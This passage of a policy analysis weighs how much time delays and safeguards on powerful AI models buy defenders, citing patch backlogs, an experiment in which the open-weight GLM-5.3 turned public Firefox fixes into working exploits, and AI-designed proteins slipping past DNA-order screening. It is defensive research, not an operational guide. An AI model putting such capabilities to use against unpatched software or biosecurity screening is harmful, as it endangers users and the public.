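Nobody has measured how widely the patches have been installed. Anthropic notes that a released patch may not be widely installed, and its dashboard doesn't track installation. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026 that, according to Moody's, vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting typically take three months to patch. If less urgent vulnerabilities take at least as long, many patches released in the last weeks of the head start were installed after it ended.

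VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. The head start may have let defenders protect users before attackers took an interest. Equally, most of these flaws may never have been much use to an attacker, which is VulnCheck's interpretation. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to compare these flaws with others of similar severity that defenders had no early warning of.

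### Gold Eagle

To speed up repairs, the White House launched Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026. This clearinghouse collects reports of flaws from government and industry, uses AI to help rank them, and coordinates the patching. Hsiao (2026) reported in *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap* that analysts immediately asked whether it could get flaws fixed as well as found.

Gold Eagle has little power to make that happen. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), it coordinates companies but doesn't order them to fix anything. At launch, the administration hadn't named an agency to run it or explained how it would protect a collection of unpatched flaws that would be valuable to attackers. A month later, the experts in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major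 challenges* (2026) called the government's promises overblown, though they thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. That would be of some use to a maintainer in Stenberg's position. Gold Eagle doesn't appear to have published a count of the fixes it has brought about, so it isn't yet evidence that defenders used the time.

### When comparable models arrived

Anthropic had expected the head start to last longer than it did. On 2 June it predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. Its deputy security chief reportedly expected open models to catch up in seven to ten months, with about 18 hard months after that. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and less than three months after the June prediction. One model isn't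 "many companies", so Anthropic's prediction may still come true as worded. But a hospital that joined the programme in June and planned for the earliest date in the range lost half the time it was counting on. If the 18 hard months began with GLM-5.3, they run until early 2028, so it is too soon to judge that part of the forecast.

On 8 September, shortly after the weights came out, VulnCheck counted 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's ledger, compared with 26,153 findings. The broader count of patches would have been higher, but no higher than the 629 counted in November. Most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic knew about were evidently still unfixed when attackers got a comparable tool for finding them.

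Models other than GLM-5.3 were also a concern. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) describes tests by the security company XBOW in which cheaper models, including the older GLM-5.2, could largely complete moderately complex hacking tasks that such models had failed six months earlier. A defender who prepares only for the next top model may not notice when a cheaper one becomes good enough to use in an attack.

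Several serious flaws in widely used software came to light in October. The best known were in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. The Next Web reported that PHP issued emergency patches on 21 October for two critical flaws, which researchers had found using OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws had leaked before the patches were released. By 26 October, according to SC Media UK, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks.

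This looks more like a success for defenders than a failure. Friendly researchers found the flaws first, and the patches came out before any known wave of attacks. But the defenders were using closed models, and nothing in these accounts connects the flaws to an open-weight model. The leak also shows how hard it is to keep a secret when hundreds of large sites need to act on it at once.

In a nervous defence of open models at the end of that month, Lambert took some comfort from a Wall Street Journal report that emergency responders were strained, which he saw as a sign that people were at least doing the work. He was arguing against predictions like one from the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos Preview in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster". By Lambert's account, the chaos had so far affected the people who run large digital products but hadn't reached the public.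 We can't tell from this whether the head start protected the public or GLM-5.3 is less dangerous than people feared.

### The gap between a fix and its delivery

Firefox is the clearest test of what remains exposed when defenders work quickly, because Mozilla was among the fastest to use Mythos Preview. The browser's code is public, so anyone can see a security fix as soon as Mozilla adds it, but users receive it later. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) gives further details of the experiment in which GLM-5.3 attacked Firefox during that gap. The model broke into six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only what was public on each version's release date. It had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

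The price of about $1,000 per attack excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, much of it on building a realistic test environment. A criminal group would have to do some of that preparation too, but only once. The researchers spent about the same amount on Google's Chrome without success. They consider this weak evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger model might have worked.

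The results suggest that Mozilla's 271 fixes could also help attackers. Every fix in a public codebase shows attackers where a flaw was, so a vendor that writes patches faster without delivering them faster gives attackers more to work with. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports a similar argument by Anil Madhavapeddy, who thinks AI agents are undermining the agreements by which open-source projects keep flaws quiet until a patch is ready. The agents can turn small public clues into a working attack. Keeping the source code private helps less than it used to, because Mythos Preview can work from the finished program, as Anthropic has shown with Windows.

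Vendors can shorten the wait by keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and moving them out of test versions sooner, as Ament and colleagues suggest. Firefox and Chrome now both ship updates every week, which still leaves time for an attack that takes a day or two to prepare. But the attacks on the latest Firefox versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla patched it on 27 October after the researchers reported it, which should make the next attack harder.

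### Defences that take years

Biological defences take far longer to put in place than software patches, which a company can send to millions of computers overnight. Many companies that make DNA to order have screened their orders since 2009, when they formed a voluntary consortium. In 2024 the White House published a framework requiring scientists with federal funding to buy from companies that screen. In May 2025 an executive order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace it. When the deadline passed without a new version, American companies still had no general legal duty to screen.

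Parts of the system can improve faster. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins could get past the screening software. The team had told the suppliers in confidence, much as a researcher who finds a security flaw tells the software vendor, and the suppliers had updated their products before the paper came out. About 3% of the most worrying designs still got past the updated software. This repair was relatively quick, but it still took about two years from the project's start in 2023 to publication, even though it involved only a handful of programs whose makers were willing to help.

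Nobody can start on a vaccine for a particular engineered virus until the virus exists. Companies took about eleven months to get from the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus to the first authorised doses, and in 2021 the vaccine coalition CEPI set a target of 100 days. A safeguard that delays an attack by three months gives vaccine makers three more months to build factories and work on vaccines that cover whole families of viruses, if somebody pays for that, but no extra time to work on the virus used in the attack. In August 2025 the US government cancelled 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, which are the fastest kind to design.

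Stockpiles are quicker to build but easy to neglect. The United States handed out about 85 million high-grade masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic, and had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived more than ten years later. The 2009 pandemic was an unmistakable warning, and the government had far more time to act on it than any safeguard is likely to provide.

For abusive imagery, the main defences are laws and police work. The US Take It Down Act, signed on 19 May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It gave online platforms another year to set up a process for removing such images within 48 hours of a complaint. That duty therefore took effect more than three years after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the image model that offenders were still using in 2026. The British government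 announced in February 2025 that it would ban AI tools designed to make sexual images of children. In the same month, police in 19 countries arrested 25 people in a Europol-coordinated operation against a group sharing such images. The main suspect, a Danish man, had been arrested in November 2024.

These measures work differently from a patch, because a law doesn't make the model less able to produce an image and the police usually act after the harm is done. A delay could keep a new model away from casual offenders until a legal duty to remove images or a ban on the tools takes effect. Three months would rarely be long enough unless the start date was already set.

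### What a delay of each length could buy

None of these cases tested a tamper-resistant safeguard. Anthropic withheld a closed model, and PHP's defenders relied on a secret. Ament and colleagues met no refusals from GLM-5.3 or the companies that hosted it, so they had nothing to remove. But the cases show how fast defenders work, which helps us estimate what a safeguard would have been worth if it had held.

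Suppose GLM-5.3 had come with a safeguard that nobody could remove for three months, until late November. By then, Mozilla would have replaced all six vulnerable Firefox releases and patched the second flaw. Website owners would have had a month to install the PHP patches. At the rate seen since May, open-source maintainers would have patched about 300 more of the flaws Anthropic had reported, or 7% of the November backlog. The delay would have lasted the full three months only if no equally capable model had been released without a safeguard sooner. Ament and colleagues expected the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro to be released in early November, and early results suggested that it might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work. Releasing it then without a safeguard would have cut the delay to about ten weeks.

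A safeguard that held for only a few days would have protected at most one Firefox release, and only if one was waiting. The next fix would have opened a new gap. Mozilla could do much more good by permanently shortening the wait for each update by a few days, which doesn't require a safeguard.

In biology, even a year's delay would help mainly with work already well advanced, such as a screening rule about to take effect or a mask order awaiting delivery. A safeguard would have to last several years to give defenders time to build a new defence from scratch, and the empty mask stockpile of 2020 suggests that time alone would not be enough.
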